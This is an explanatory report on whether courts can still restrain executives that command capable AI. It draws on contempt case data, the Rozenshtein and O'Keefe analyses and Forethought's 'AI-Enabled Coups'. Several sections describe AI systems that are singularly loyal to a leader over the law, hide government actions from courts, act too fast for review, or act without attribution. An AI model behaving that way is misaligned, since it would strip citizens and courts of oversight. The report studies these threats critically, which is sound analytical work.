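# Will courts and other checks still restrain executives that command capable AI systems?

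## How courts get governments to obey

In a constitutional democracy, a court can rule that the government has broken the law and order it to stop, to act, or to release someone. Lawyers call this power judicial review. The government here means the executive: the president or prime minister, the ministers, and the agencies that run the police, prisons, tax office and benefits system. Judicial review is one of several checks on an elected leader between elections, alongside the legislature, auditors and inspectors, the press, and the civil service itself. Courts have almost no staff to enforce their orders, so they rely on the government to carry out rulings against it.

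Until recently, courts relied on people inside government to make it obey. A leader's order reached a detention centre or a payments office through lawyers, managers and clerks, and any of them could object, stall, talk to a reporter or obey the judge instead. AI systems can now do part of this work. How that affects the courts' power over a leader depends on where that power came from, which legal scholars mostly took for granted until lately.

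Alexander Hamilton gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Federalist 78* (1788), one of a series of essays defending the proposed US Constitution. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help even to make its judgments effective. Hamilton meant this partly as reassurance, since a branch that weak could not endanger liberty by itself. He saw danger in a union between the courts and another branch, in which judges would be separate in name but depend on the executive in fact. His remedy was to let judges keep their posts during good behaviour, which in practice means for life. Life tenure protects judges from pressure, but it does not make officials carry out court orders.

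### Defiance, capture and cases that never arrive

Leaders who want fewer checks on their power now seldom abolish them all at once. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo counted five executive coups, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright, in the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Such coups have been giving way to what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, in which elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one through legal channels. Each change is made by a vote or a lawful decree, so the leader can present it as the will of the people.

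There are three ways a court can lose its power over an executive that commands capable AI systems. The most obvious is defiance, where the government loses a case and does not do what the order requires. An official who does what the order requires is complying, whatever they think of the judge. An agency that obeys while it appeals is also complying. Strictly speaking, an agency also complies if it obeys the order in one person's case but keeps applying its own reading of the law to everyone else. This practice is common, and *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, by the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo (2018), calls it nonacquiescence and distinguishes it from disobedience.

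An executive that captures a court through appointments, rule changes or pressure doesn't need to defy its rulings, because the executive wins its cases. In Turkey, one of Bermeo's examples, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the Constitutional Court's seventeen judges. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

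A case may also never reach a judge, either because nobody with the right to sue knows what the government did or because a statute bars the suit. In Turkey, for example, another law allowed the national intelligence agency to collect data from any organization in the country without a judge's permission or later review.

A low rate of open defiance is poor evidence that courts are strong, because an executive can use other tactics instead, such as filling the courts with appointees who won't issue orders the executive would want to defy.

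### One order, from complaint to compliance

A dispute over frozen federal money in the United States shows what happens to a court order when the courts are open and independent. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress, describes the dispute in *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025).

The case began with a complaint from a group of states that had noticed the administration was holding back their funds. Courts generally wait for someone to bring them a dispute, so someone with a grievance has to know what the government did, and the law has to let them sue. States employ budget officers who watch for missing transfers, but a person whom an agency has quietly put on a list may never find out.

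Next the judge needs facts, and the government holds most of them. A judge reviewing an agency's decision ordinarily reads the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had before it when it decided. US courts also apply a presumption of regularity, which means they assume that officials acted properly and for the reasons they gave unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* explains that the presumption can shut off discovery, the procedure that forces one side to hand over documents and answer questions, and can end some suits early. Parrillo writes that a judge who must decide whether an agency's excuses are true is "flying almost blind".

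With enough evidence, the judge can issue an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In the funding case, the Rhode Island judge first issued a temporary restraining order on January 31, 2025. This is the quickest kind, meant to prevent imminent harm while the court considers a longer-lasting order. On March 6 the judge issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is still open. These early orders matter because a programme that goes months without money may close before the final judgment. A court can instead declare a policy unlawful, pause it or annul it, but those remedies act on the policy and don't personally order any official to do anything. Only an injunction exposes an official who ignores it to punishment.

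The order then goes to the government's lawyer, who has to explain it to the agency and later tell the judge what the agency did. This is usually a Justice Department attorney, because most agencies cannot use their own lawyers in court. Parrillo thinks this arrangement helps judges a good deal, since Justice Department attorneys have a reputation before the courts to protect. But they do not run the agency. In February 2026, a judge in a Minnesota case ordered a government lawyer to pay $500 a day until the government fully complied with an earlier order. According to Lawfare, the government complied the next day and the lawyer paid nothing. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Says Its Lawyers Can’t Guarantee Agency Follows Court Orders* covers the department's position that its attorneys cannot answer for what an agency does after they explain an order.

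The agency head can obey the order, appeal it, or ask the judge for more time. In the funding case, the government appealed, the appeals court refused on February 11 to suspend the order, and the government dropped that appeal three days later. An agency head will choose to obey only if refusing has bad consequences.

US law has not settled whether a court may enjoin the president personally, so judges control most presidential action indirectly, by enjoining the subordinates the president needs to carry it out.

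An agency head who wants to obey a court still needs someone further down to release the payment, unlock the door or pull the file. Parrillo found that agencies fail to comply more often when a court orders them to act than when it orders them to stop, because acting takes money, staff and information that an agency may lack, or may say it lacks. One federal judge spent six years revising orders before the health department gave Medicare recipients clearer notices when it denied them benefits. The judge remarked at the end that "there almost always is" stonewalling in such cases.

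Finally, the judge has to learn whether the government is complying. Ten days after the first order in the funding case, the plaintiff states had told the court that the government was not complying, and the judge ordered it to end any pause in funding immediately. The judge issued a second order of this kind on April 4, after another complaint from the states. Both orders only repeated what the government already had to do, and neither carried a penalty.

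### Contempt and its limits

A court can hold someone who disobeys its order in contempt. In civil contempt, which is meant to secure compliance, the judge fines or jails the person until they obey, or makes them compensate the other side for its losses. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience with a fixed fine or jail term.

These tools work against private companies. When IBM failed to comply with a discovery order in the 1970s, a judge set a fine of $150,000 a day, about 5 percent of the company's average daily earnings. IBM apparently complied after its appeals failed. State governments can lose money too. Pennsylvania's welfare department paid more than $1.2 million in coercive fines, which an appeals court upheld in 1982, and never got the money back.

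Almost every tool a court can use against the federal government depends on the executive at some point. Fines face two obstacles, sovereign immunity, which means the government owes money only where it has consented to, and the constitutional rule that money can leave the treasury only if Congress appropriates it. To jail someone, a court needs the US Marshals Service, which is part of the Justice Department. Criminal contempt needs a prosecutor. If the government's own attorneys decline the case, federal rules require the judge to appoint someone else, though some lawyers doubt that the appointment is constitutional. The president can then pardon anyone who is convicted. ABA Journal's *Could courts run out of options if federal officials defy court orders?* covers these obstacles in turn. The pardon power does not reach civil contempt, so a judge determined to coerce an official would choose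 that route, but would still need the marshals to jail the official.

Scholars disagree about how much it matters that the marshals belong to the executive branch. A statute requires them to carry out all lawful court orders, and Parrillo points out that they routinely do. A president who called them off would openly break that statute, along with a norm against presidential defiance that Parrillo described in 2018 as unbroken since the nineteenth century. David Noll's *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive* (2025) argues that courts can also work around the marshals, for example by imposing penalties that involve no custody or by appointing their own deputies. The law professors Morrison and Pildes, quoted in ABA Journal, observe that defiance is never a single decision, because a president who keeps it up has to draw more and more officials, including the marshals, into breaking the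 law.

Parrillo's study is the best evidence on what judges have done with these powers in practice. Appeals courts tend to decide such cases on narrow grounds, so their published opinions reveal little. Parrillo and a team of researchers therefore searched trial court records. In one database they found more than 650 opinions that seriously considered contempt against a federal agency, almost all from after 1945, and in 67 of those suits a judge had made a contempt finding. In another, which covers court dockets since about 1990, they found more than 1,400 suits in which someone had sought contempt against an agency, roughly one a week. Those yielded 15 more findings, for a total of 82 suits in which a court held the federal government or one of its officials in contempt, including some findings that a higher court later overturned. Parrillo also read unpublished briefs and orders in about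 fifty of the most important disputes and interviewed about a dozen lawyers, partly to check that the search had missed nothing major.

Findings, then, do happen. Penalties mostly do not.

| Penalty | Times judges tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the agency | 13 | Blocked, except for three tiny fines that nobody appealed |
| Jail for an official | 4, counting credible threats | Nobody spent more than a few hours in custody |
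| Fine on an official | 9 | Held against disobedient agencies in three cases, at $2,000 to $6,500 in 2017 dollars |

Higher courts have sometimes stepped in just before an official was punished. In 1951 the Secretary of Commerce was two days from jail for evading a judgment when the Supreme Court delayed the penalty, and the plaintiffs then settled at a steep discount. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, accused the other justices of signalling that they were unwilling to punish a government that broke the law. Yet the higher courts have also avoided ruling that such penalties are unavailable. They rely on reasons specific to each case, which leaves officials with a slight fear of jail. Trial judges still disagree about whether the penalties are available. Michael Farbiarz of New Jersey imposed none, but wrote in March 2026 that "the full range of contempt sanctions is available" against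 federal officials, as Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judges Are Slowly Realizing They Can Treat Trump Like Anyone Else* reports. A judge elsewhere held that some forms of contempt sanction are not allowed.

Parrillo argues that agencies still obey because of shame. Federal officials live among lawyers, colleagues and professional peers who expect them to follow court orders, and a contempt finding shows them all that the officials did not. An environmental policy institute that studied the Environmental Protection Agency reported that the agency's top managers took the threat of contempt personally "even though the threat is not real". Parrillo also collects cases in which an agency that had delayed for years moved quickly once someone merely asked for a contempt finding.

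The evidence that shame moves agencies is weaker. Fines that higher courts blocked are fairly easy to count, but the effect of shame is hard to isolate because the same agency also faced tighter deadlines, embarrassing disclosures and a faint chance of jail. Searching for contempt cases also doesn't reveal how many orders agencies obeyed without dispute, or how many they evaded without anyone going back to court. Still, something makes officials comply, and the record almost rules out the regular use of penalties as the explanation.

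A case from the autumn of 2026 fits the pattern closely. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers in Colorado were releasing people on judges' orders and re-arresting them within moments. They did this to at least eighteen people in nine days, according to MPR News' *Colorado judge finds ICE in contempt for instant re-arrests* (2026). Those people had filed habeas corpus petitions, which ask a court to order the release of someone the government is holding unlawfully. On November 18 Judge Charlotte Sweeney held the government and a local ICE official in contempt over one of the re-arrests. She imposed no penalty, because another official had sworn that the practice stopped after the first hearing. Questioning officials under oath in open court seems to have been enough to stop the re-arrests, at least in Colorado and for now.

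Parrillo had already identified two weaknesses of shame. It works only while disobedience looks rare and deviant, which gives judges a reason not to publicize disobedience. It also works only on officials who care what the legal community thinks, and Parrillo warned that partisan division could become so deep that one party's members would see no disgrace in a contempt finding against their own side. The United States may now be testing both conditions. Fortune (2026) counts 31 recent lawsuits over non-compliance, and Trump administration officials eventually backed down in about a third of them. Higher courts have also continued to step in. In April 2026, an appeals panel halted a judge's inquiry into whether officials had ignored an order against deportation flights to El Salvador. The full appeals court heard the dispute on September 29 and gave no date for a ruling, but it sounded more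 sympathetic to the judge, according to AP (2026).

### Where AI enters

In this report, a capable AI system is one that can do work that governments have so far needed officials to do. It might read a case file and draft the decision, work out what a claimant is owed and release the money, choose whom to investigate, or write an agency's reply to a judge. Many such systems are AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Spam filters and programs that calculate tax bills by fixed rules do not count.

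US agencies already use AI widely. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites a total of 3,611 uses from the April 13, 2026 version of the federal government's AI inventory. Agencies classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact, meaning that they weigh heavily in decisions about people's rights or safety. These figures are a poor measure of how much authority the software has. A tool that searches old memos and a tool that helps decide who gets a benefit each count as one use, and the total does not show how many officials' tasks have passed to a machine. The direction of change is clearer, since the White House told agencies in an April 2025 memorandum to speed up adoption.

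The officials around these systems are becoming fewer and easier to dismiss. Caputo lists large staff cuts, a 2026 rule that lets the government fire some career officials at will, and *Trump v. Slaughter*. In that decision of June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's ninety-year-old power to shield the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. The decision moves the law much closer to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president controls all executive power, including the removal of officials. People are still involved in every step between a judge's order and its result, but a president can now replace them more easily, with other people or with software.

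There are four competing views of how AI will affect courts' power over governments. The first is that AI removes the human cooperation that court orders depend on, because a leader whose AI workforce obeys nobody else no longer needs officials who might refuse an order. The second is that obedience to courts has always depended on politics, so judges will keep their power as long as a leader would lose support by defying them, whether people or AI do the government's work. The third and more hopeful view, which Caputo holds, is that AI can make government easier to check by letting courts, legislators and the public ask questions about huge official records at little cost. The fourth is that governments should use only AI agents built to refuse illegal actions, even when the leader orders them.

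## The view that AI removes the human cooperation courts rely on

On this view, courts get most of their power from a leader's need for human officials, and capable AI can end that need. Judges would keep all their formal powers, but the executive branch they issue orders to would have fewer and fewer people who might side with the court.

Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, makes the legal case at length. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, learned as a junior attorney in the Justice Department that the federal bureaucracy is very hard to govern. He quotes Harry Truman's 1952 prediction of what would happen when Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to the army, gave orders from the Oval Office: "And nothing will happen." One person can't supervise nearly three million employees, who can stall, misread their instructions or not know what the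 president wants. Rozenshtein concludes that the real limit on presidents has always been practical, whatever the Constitution allowed them.

### What unitary executive theory gives a president

Article II of the US Constitution places "the executive Power" in "a President". Supporters of unitary executive theory infer that anyone else who uses this power does so on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to direct them and to fire them if they refuse. In 1789 James Madison called this hierarchy a "chain of dependence", in which officers at every level depend on the president and the president depends on the community. Under this theory, voters control the executive branch by electing the president, who controls everyone else in it.

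The Supreme Court has ruled both for and against the theory over the past century. In 1926 it upheld a president's power to fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In 1935 it let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices, from dismissal without cause. In 1988 it rejected the theory with one dissent. *A President Unbound* traces the modern version to young lawyers in the Reagan administration, including John Roberts and Samuel Alito, both now on the Court. Roberts wrote the majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which adopted the theory by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

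The ruling's majority left open whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, falls under the same rule. In a separate decision that day, the Court held that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). It is also unclear how far down the hierarchy the power to fire now reaches. The administrative law scholar Gillian Metzger told ABA Journal that the opinion's language could cover virtually all federal employees, although other precedents still protect them.

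Even if the theory won completely in court, Truman's problem would remain. A president who can fire the head of an agency still doesn't know what the agency's staff did today. Rozenshtein discussed this with Jack Goldsmith, a fellow law professor, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the day the justices heard argument in *Slaughter*. He said that controlling the bureaucracy is a managerial and technical problem more than a legal one, and that AI could solve it within three to five years.

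### Five mechanisms

Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Four expand what a president can do: emergency powers, "perfect enforcement", "information dominance" and national security secrecy. The fifth gives the president closer control over how the whole executive branch uses its powers.

Courts have usually deferred to presidents in emergencies, with some famous exceptions, but the damage was limited because the emergencies ended. Rozenshtein expects AI to give hostile states and groups a permanent ability to attack power grids, banks and water systems, so the emergency might never end. Surveillance that a president set up during a 48-hour crisis would stay on afterwards. The president's own AI systems might also determine what counts as a threat.

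Police and prosecutors lack the staff to pursue every violation, so they choose which ones to pursue, and courts mostly decline to review a decision not to act. Software that found every visa overstay and opened a case against each person would remove the staffing limit and the need to choose. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would let minor offences go, so full enforcement would punish people more severely than Congress intended. A judge might still find little to object to, because the president could claim to be applying the statute as written and treating everyone alike.

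Information dominance could make it less politically damaging for a president to defy a court, because voters can't punish a president for ignoring a ruling they never hear about. The First Amendment doesn't limit the government's own speech, but until now the cost of writing and sending messages has limited its volume. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which courts rule against the president and an AI system responds with millions of personalized messages, while news of the rulings disappears from people's feeds.

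On national security, Rozenshtein borrows law professor Ashley Deeks's idea of a "double black box." The inner box is an AI system whose decisions even its designers can't fully explain, and the outer box is the classification that hides it from judges and legislators. In Rozenshtein's example, a US military AI responds to an overnight cyberattack on the electrical grid by disabling the attacker's networks within three minutes, and Congress learns of it from the news. This example doesn't fit well with the rest of his argument, because the president had no part in the counterattack either and learns of it only afterward. AI that acts too fast for courts to check may also act too fast for the leader to direct, in which case it moves power into the executive branch without moving it to the president.

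### A model of the president's preferences

The lecture takes its title from a mechanism that starts with a language model trained on everything the president has said in public, including speeches, social media posts, executive orders and signing statements. Rozenshtein calls the model "TrumpGPT". The White House would build it into the agencies' daily work, where it would check each memo, agenda and recommendation against the president's likely view. In the conversation with Goldsmith, Rozenshtein compares it to an oracle that civil servants must consult before they can carry out a decision. To keep the model accurate, White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and use the president's reactions to update it.

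Rozenshtein estimates that even a president who enjoys policy detail can now attend to only perhaps twenty or thirty issues. Everything else goes to middle management. With the model, the president could have an "opinion" on a wetlands permit or organic food labelling without having thought about either.

The model could also make decisions itself. Rozenshtein guesses that about 99 percent of what the executive branch does, by volume, is deciding individual cases, such as disability claims, import fees and applications to stay in the country. He thinks it would be fairly easy to build a model that scores every asylum application. A president hostile to asylum could tune it to reject nearly everyone, and a successor could tune it to do the opposite. Today, many officials have to carry out a change like that, and some of them will apply it grudgingly or read it narrowly.

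The clearance step would let the White House see and stop an official who meant to obey a court order. In the 2025 funding dispute, an agency employee could have released a payment because the court ordered it. Under Rozenshtein's scheme, that employee would first have to clear the payment with the president's model.

Goldsmith doubted that the model would work. He cited a US strike in September 2025 on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, which the military followed with a second strike. Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike, and Goldsmith asked how a model could have predicted that. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. He said AI would help least with prominent decisions like this one, where close aides already know what the president wants, and most in obscure offices that no political appointee watches. Rozenshtein also argued that the model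 doesn't have to be a perfect agent, only a better one than the official it replaces. Goldsmith also doubted that the US government had the competence to build such a system in three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that this was true for the government as a whole, but said that even a 10 percent more powerful executive would be a very big deal. This claim is less dramatic and harder to dismiss, but it still assumes that a leader can get AI to do what the leader wants, which is open to doubt.

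Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he expects the bigger gain in power to come from information flowing up to a single model in the Oval Office. He describes separate AI agents for areas such as defence, the treasury and foreign affairs, which read the government's classified and unclassified data and report to one hub that the president consults. Most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli notes the president need not comply with. The two designs would work well together. Officials who quietly comply with a judge rely on the White House not noticing, and a president with DiNapoli's system would be much more likely to notice.

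Thin evidence suggests that such monitoring has already begun. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, emailed federal employees and asked them to list what they had accomplished that week. Rozenshtein said in his lecture that DOGE used AI to judge from such replies whether each person's work was essential. But six weeks later he told Goldsmith that he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far DOGE had got.

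### Is control by an elected leader a bad thing?

Goldsmith also asked why any of this should worry someone who believes in democracy, since the president is elected and civil servants are not. If voters choose someone who promises to cut a programme, an official who drags out the cut for four years is thwarting the voters' choice. The majority in *Slaughter* reasoned similarly, holding that only officials whom the president can fire are accountable to the president, and through the president to the people. Rozenshtein doesn't think this is a good argument, but he recognises that if the president speaks for the whole nation, then government by a model that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions is the most democratic ever designed.

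Rozenshtein gave Goldsmith two answers. The first was to imagine the same power in the hands of a president you can't stand, which should persuade almost anyone in a divided country. The second was that a balance between the president, Congress and a partly independent civil service may express what the public wants better than one person does. That will persuade only people who already reject unitary executive theory, as Rozenshtein more or less admitted when he said that the argument then becomes one about democratic theory.

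The objection is narrower for courts than Goldsmith's question suggests. An election gives a president a claim to choose among lawful policies, and an official who stalls one out of personal dislike has no obvious democratic defence. But an elected legislature wrote the statutes that courts enforce, and the same article of the Constitution that gives the president executive power also requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. A president's election victory therefore gives subordinates no reason to help break those laws. Goldsmith assumed in his question that the law constrains the AI. Rozenshtein replied that this assumption "is doing a lot of work", since nobody is yet sure how to build such a constraint or whether Congress would require it.

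### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A judge has already considered a case involving a cruder version of the president's model. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million in total. The grants had gone through a slow process that Congress designed. Expert panels review each application, staff make a recommendation, a council that includes 26 private citizens advises, and then the chair decides. Chairs follow the council's advice more than 90 percent of the time.

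When cancelling the humanities grants, DOGE employees used ChatGPT to search them for any connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a target of the president's executive orders. They admitted this under oath, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. They also overrode the recommendations of the agency's leaders (LCW, *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*). The projects that officials labelled as connected to DEI included an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*).

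Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ruled that the grant cancellations violated the First and Fifth Amendments and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them, and she barred the government from enforcing them. She had issued a temporary block in 2025, but the final ruling came thirteen months after the cancellations, when some of the grant periods had already ended.

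Both sides can use this case. A few people with an ordinary chatbot quickly undid the work of panels, staff and council members, and the experts who knew the grants couldn't stop them. But the scholars won, partly because there were still people to question. McMahon decided the case on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the DOGE employees. ChatGPT only sorted the grants, and the agency's acting chairman signed the letters. The case is good evidence that AI can replace the people who would have slowed a decision down. Because people still made the decision, it is weak evidence about what would happen if AI replaced them too.

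The US health department has also used software from the data company Palantir to check grant applications and job descriptions against the president's orders on diversity and gender, according to The Story Exchange, citing *Wired*.

### Four threats to the rule of law

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) examine what officials do for a legal system beyond doing their jobs. They identify four threats, each affecting a different step on the way from a government's act to an effective court order.

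The first argument for this view is that AI systems would obey more readily than human officials do. US law protects officials who refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute those who go along, and officials have their own moral and political commitments. None of this applies to software, which developers will by default optimize to obey the people in charge of it.

AI would also make government secrets easier to keep. People inside the government exposed the massacre at My Lai, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and, in Edward Snowden's case, surveillance programmes. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agencies to insist on AI systems that keep secrets, and officials to notice this and give those systems their most controversial work. More cases would then never reach a judge, which might hurt courts more than open defiance would.

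AI agents can also act together, faster than any human agency can. An injunction helps only if a judge can issue it before the harm is complete. If the government finishes first, the injured person has to seek compensation, which is hard to get from the federal government and sometimes useless.

Finally, an AI agent working online may leave no sign that it belongs to the government. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of someone hacking a rival politician. The victim might suspect the administration but be unable to prove it in court. In the humanities case, by contrast, the court knew that the government had used ChatGPT. The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, but McMahon saw "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT" (reprinted by SDNY Blog). Judges seem well able to reject that excuse, but they can't do much when they don't know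 who used the AI.

All four threats arise by default. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could build government AI that reports abuses to Congress or complies automatically with court orders. They don't treat the question as hopeless, but they think the time to settle it is before agencies deploy such systems widely.

### Singular loyalty

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start by observing that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power around. An AI workforce could be singularly loyal, meaning it would carry out one leader's instructions even when they conflicted with the law or with the institution it worked for. Loyalty here means only that the leader's instructions take priority.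 It involves no feeling, and the leader wouldn't have to earn or maintain it.

Davidson and colleagues do not expect government AI to be loyal to a single leader by default, because they think legislators, the press and the public would push for systems that follow the law. But they give reasons why a leader might get singular loyalty anyway. A president has legitimate authority over the executive branch and can ask for obedient systems without admitting to any plan to seize power, and in a war or other crisis people would examine the request less closely. It is also hard to specify what a law-abiding system should do. A court would most need the AI's help when a judge says an order is binding and the president's lawyers say it is void, but an instruction to follow the law doesn't settle whom the AI should obey in that situation.

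In one scenario, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign in protest and the press objects, but the courts, under pressure from the president, allow the deployment.

The paper, best known for its discussion of robot armies, also describes how elected leaders could weaken checks on their power without any military AI. This is closer to what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, and it hardly ever requires a leader to disobey a judge. Governments hold many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use all of these powers, and use them selectively against opponents. AI systems loyal to the leader could replace the staff of bodies that exist to check the leader, such as electoral commissions. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might care less about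 keeping citizens prosperous, as some oil states do. A leader with better AI than anyone else could find gaps in constitutional safeguards and dismantle the safeguards one at a time, with a plausible excuse for each.

In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that leaders who grab power today need an ideology their followers can accept, which limits how brazen they can be. AI systems would follow instructions "with far fewer qualms", so the leader could drop the pretence sooner. Much of the rest of the argument depends on the leader having AI that others lack. If courts, opposition parties and reporters had AI as good as the leader's, they could look for the same legal gaps as the leader and warn people about them.

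### How capable the AI has to be

The people who hold this view don't all have the same technology in mind.

| What AI would do | AI it requires |
|---|---|
| Check memos, grants or staff emails against the president's stated views | Systems that existed in 2025, according to Rozenshtein |
| Score every asylum application by one adjustable standard | Also within reach in 2025, according to Rozenshtein |
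| Do most of the computer work of civil servants | Agents as competent as a human expert at any task on a computer, in the definition O'Keefe and colleagues use |
| Outplan all opponents in politics and law, or replace soldiers | Systems better than top human experts, with robots for the soldiers, according to Forethought |

In October 2025 Rozenshtein expected AI to produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest. AI was producing them by autumn 2026, so the more demanding rows look less remote than they did when these authors wrote. However, O'Keefe and colleagues describe government adoption of software as slow and clumsy, and they expect it to keep lagging behind the private sector.

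The table also shows that only part of the view applies so far. Screening and scoring let a president watch officials closely and overrule them often, which weakens officials as a check, but the president still needs them. The claim that a leader can do without officials who might refuse an order applies only from the third row onward.

### Twenty officials or twenty copies

A calculation shows why replacing people with copies of one model could matter even if the model were no more obedient than the people. Suppose an illegal order needs twenty officials to all act, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty comply is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. The order therefore fails nearly two times in three, even though each official is very likely to obey.

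The work could instead go to twenty copies of one AI model that also has a 5 percent chance of refusing such an order. If the copies all decide alike, all twenty refuse 5 percent of the time and all twenty comply the other 95 percent. The average is still one refusal per order, the same as with twenty people. But the people's refusals are spread over many more orders, and a single refusal stops an order, so the people block more orders than the copies, which block only 5 percent.

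The example is misleading unless each official can block the order alone. If the leader needs only eighteen of the twenty, the order gets past the human officials about 92 percent of the time, and the copies improve those odds very little. Davidson made a similar point about coups to Filan, saying that a loyal tenth of the forces can be enough if the other nine-tenths do nothing.

It also leaves out the power to fire people. If the leader can replace each official who refuses one time, with someone equally likely to refuse, the chance of ending up with twenty who comply rises to about 95 percent, the same as with the copies. On these numbers, a president would gain as much from being able to dismiss ordinary civil servants at will as from having an AI workforce. However, replacing software can be faster and attract less attention, because firing people takes time and gives them a reason to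 talk to reporters.

Real officials do not decide independently either. A memo from an agency's lawyers can lead many of them to refuse at once, and a threat from above can lead many to obey. The more similar their decisions are, the more they resemble the copies. Copies with different instructions and files may also disagree. The 5 percent figure is invented too, and evidence is needed to establish how often officials actually refuse. The same arithmetic would help the courts if a model reliably refused illegal orders, which is part of the appeal of law-following AI.

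Friction among officials can also work against courts. If a judge orders an agency to restore a benefit, and twenty people must each act but each has a 5 percent chance of stalling, the chance of full compliance is the same 36 percent. The judge in Parrillo's study who spent six years getting clearer notices for Medicare recipients faced this kind of friction. It also delays lawful policy. Caputo argues that layers of procedure have slowed American agencies without securing democratic control over them, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that having a president who can get things done has real benefits.

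Nicholas Bednar, who is also working with Rozenshtein on AI and the presidency, argues in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (2025) that presidential power over policy requires both control of an agency and capable staff within it. Until now, a president who drove out independent-minded experts risked being left with an agency that obeyed but couldn't do much. AI could supply the expertise without the independence. A president who meant to obey the courts could then carry out their orders faster and more completely than any previous president, while one who meant to defy them would meet less resistance. Compliance might improve on average, even as the rare case of deliberate defiance became much harder to stop.

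## The view that obedience to courts depends on politics

People who hold this view agree with Rozenshtein that courts can't force a government to do anything. But they argue that leaders have always been able to defy judges and mostly don't, because they would lose votes, allies or their office. On this view, AI weakens courts only if it changes what leaders would lose by defying them, however many officials it replaces.

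### Why citizens have to act together

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast asked why any ruler respects citizens' rights. His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can survive with one group's support but falls if both resist. When the ruler seizes property from one group, the victims want to resist but will fail unless the other group joins them. That group has lost nothing so far and would lose something by resisting, and the ruler may offer it a share of the proceeds.

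As a made-up example, suppose a group loses 1 unit by resisting and 3 units if its rights are taken away. A bystander group that looks only at the present dispute won't join in, because it would lose 1 unit and gain nothing. It joins only if it thinks that a group which stands aside now will get no help later, and that its own chance of being the next victim is above one in three.

The outcome therefore depends on what each group expects the other to do. If each expects the other not to resist, neither does, and the ruler can act against them one at a time. If each expects the other to resist, the ruler leaves both alone. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing, because the ruler respects them out of self-interest. His example is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had been able to act against one political faction, the Whigs, while the rival Tories backed the crown.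 When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two factions combined against him, and afterwards they wrote down which royal acts they would not accept.

Citizens can resist a leader together only if they agree on what counts as a violation, and people on opposite sides of politics often don't. A constitution helps them agree, and so does a court that rules on whether the leader has broken it. Hadfield and Weingast's *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* describes law in general as a shared standard of this kind. Ordinary people use it to decide who deserves punishment, then punish them by withdrawing cooperation or damaging their reputations. In this account, a court can be effective without an army, as long as enough people act on its rulings.

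### How Germany's politicians got around their court

In *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2004), Georg Vanberg studied relations between parliament and the constitutional court. He argues that politicians carry out rulings they dislike when the public supports the court and can see whether politicians are obeying it.

In August 1995 the court struck down a Bavarian rule that required a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. Chancellor Helmut Kohl called the ruling "incomprehensible", more than 30,000 people protested in Munich, and over 700,000 signed a petition. That December the Bavarian parliament passed a new law that still put a cross in every classroom. If parents objected, the school principal was to look for a compromise that respected the majority's wishes as far as possible. The public could see what Bavaria was doing, but a large part of it wanted the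 crosses to stay.

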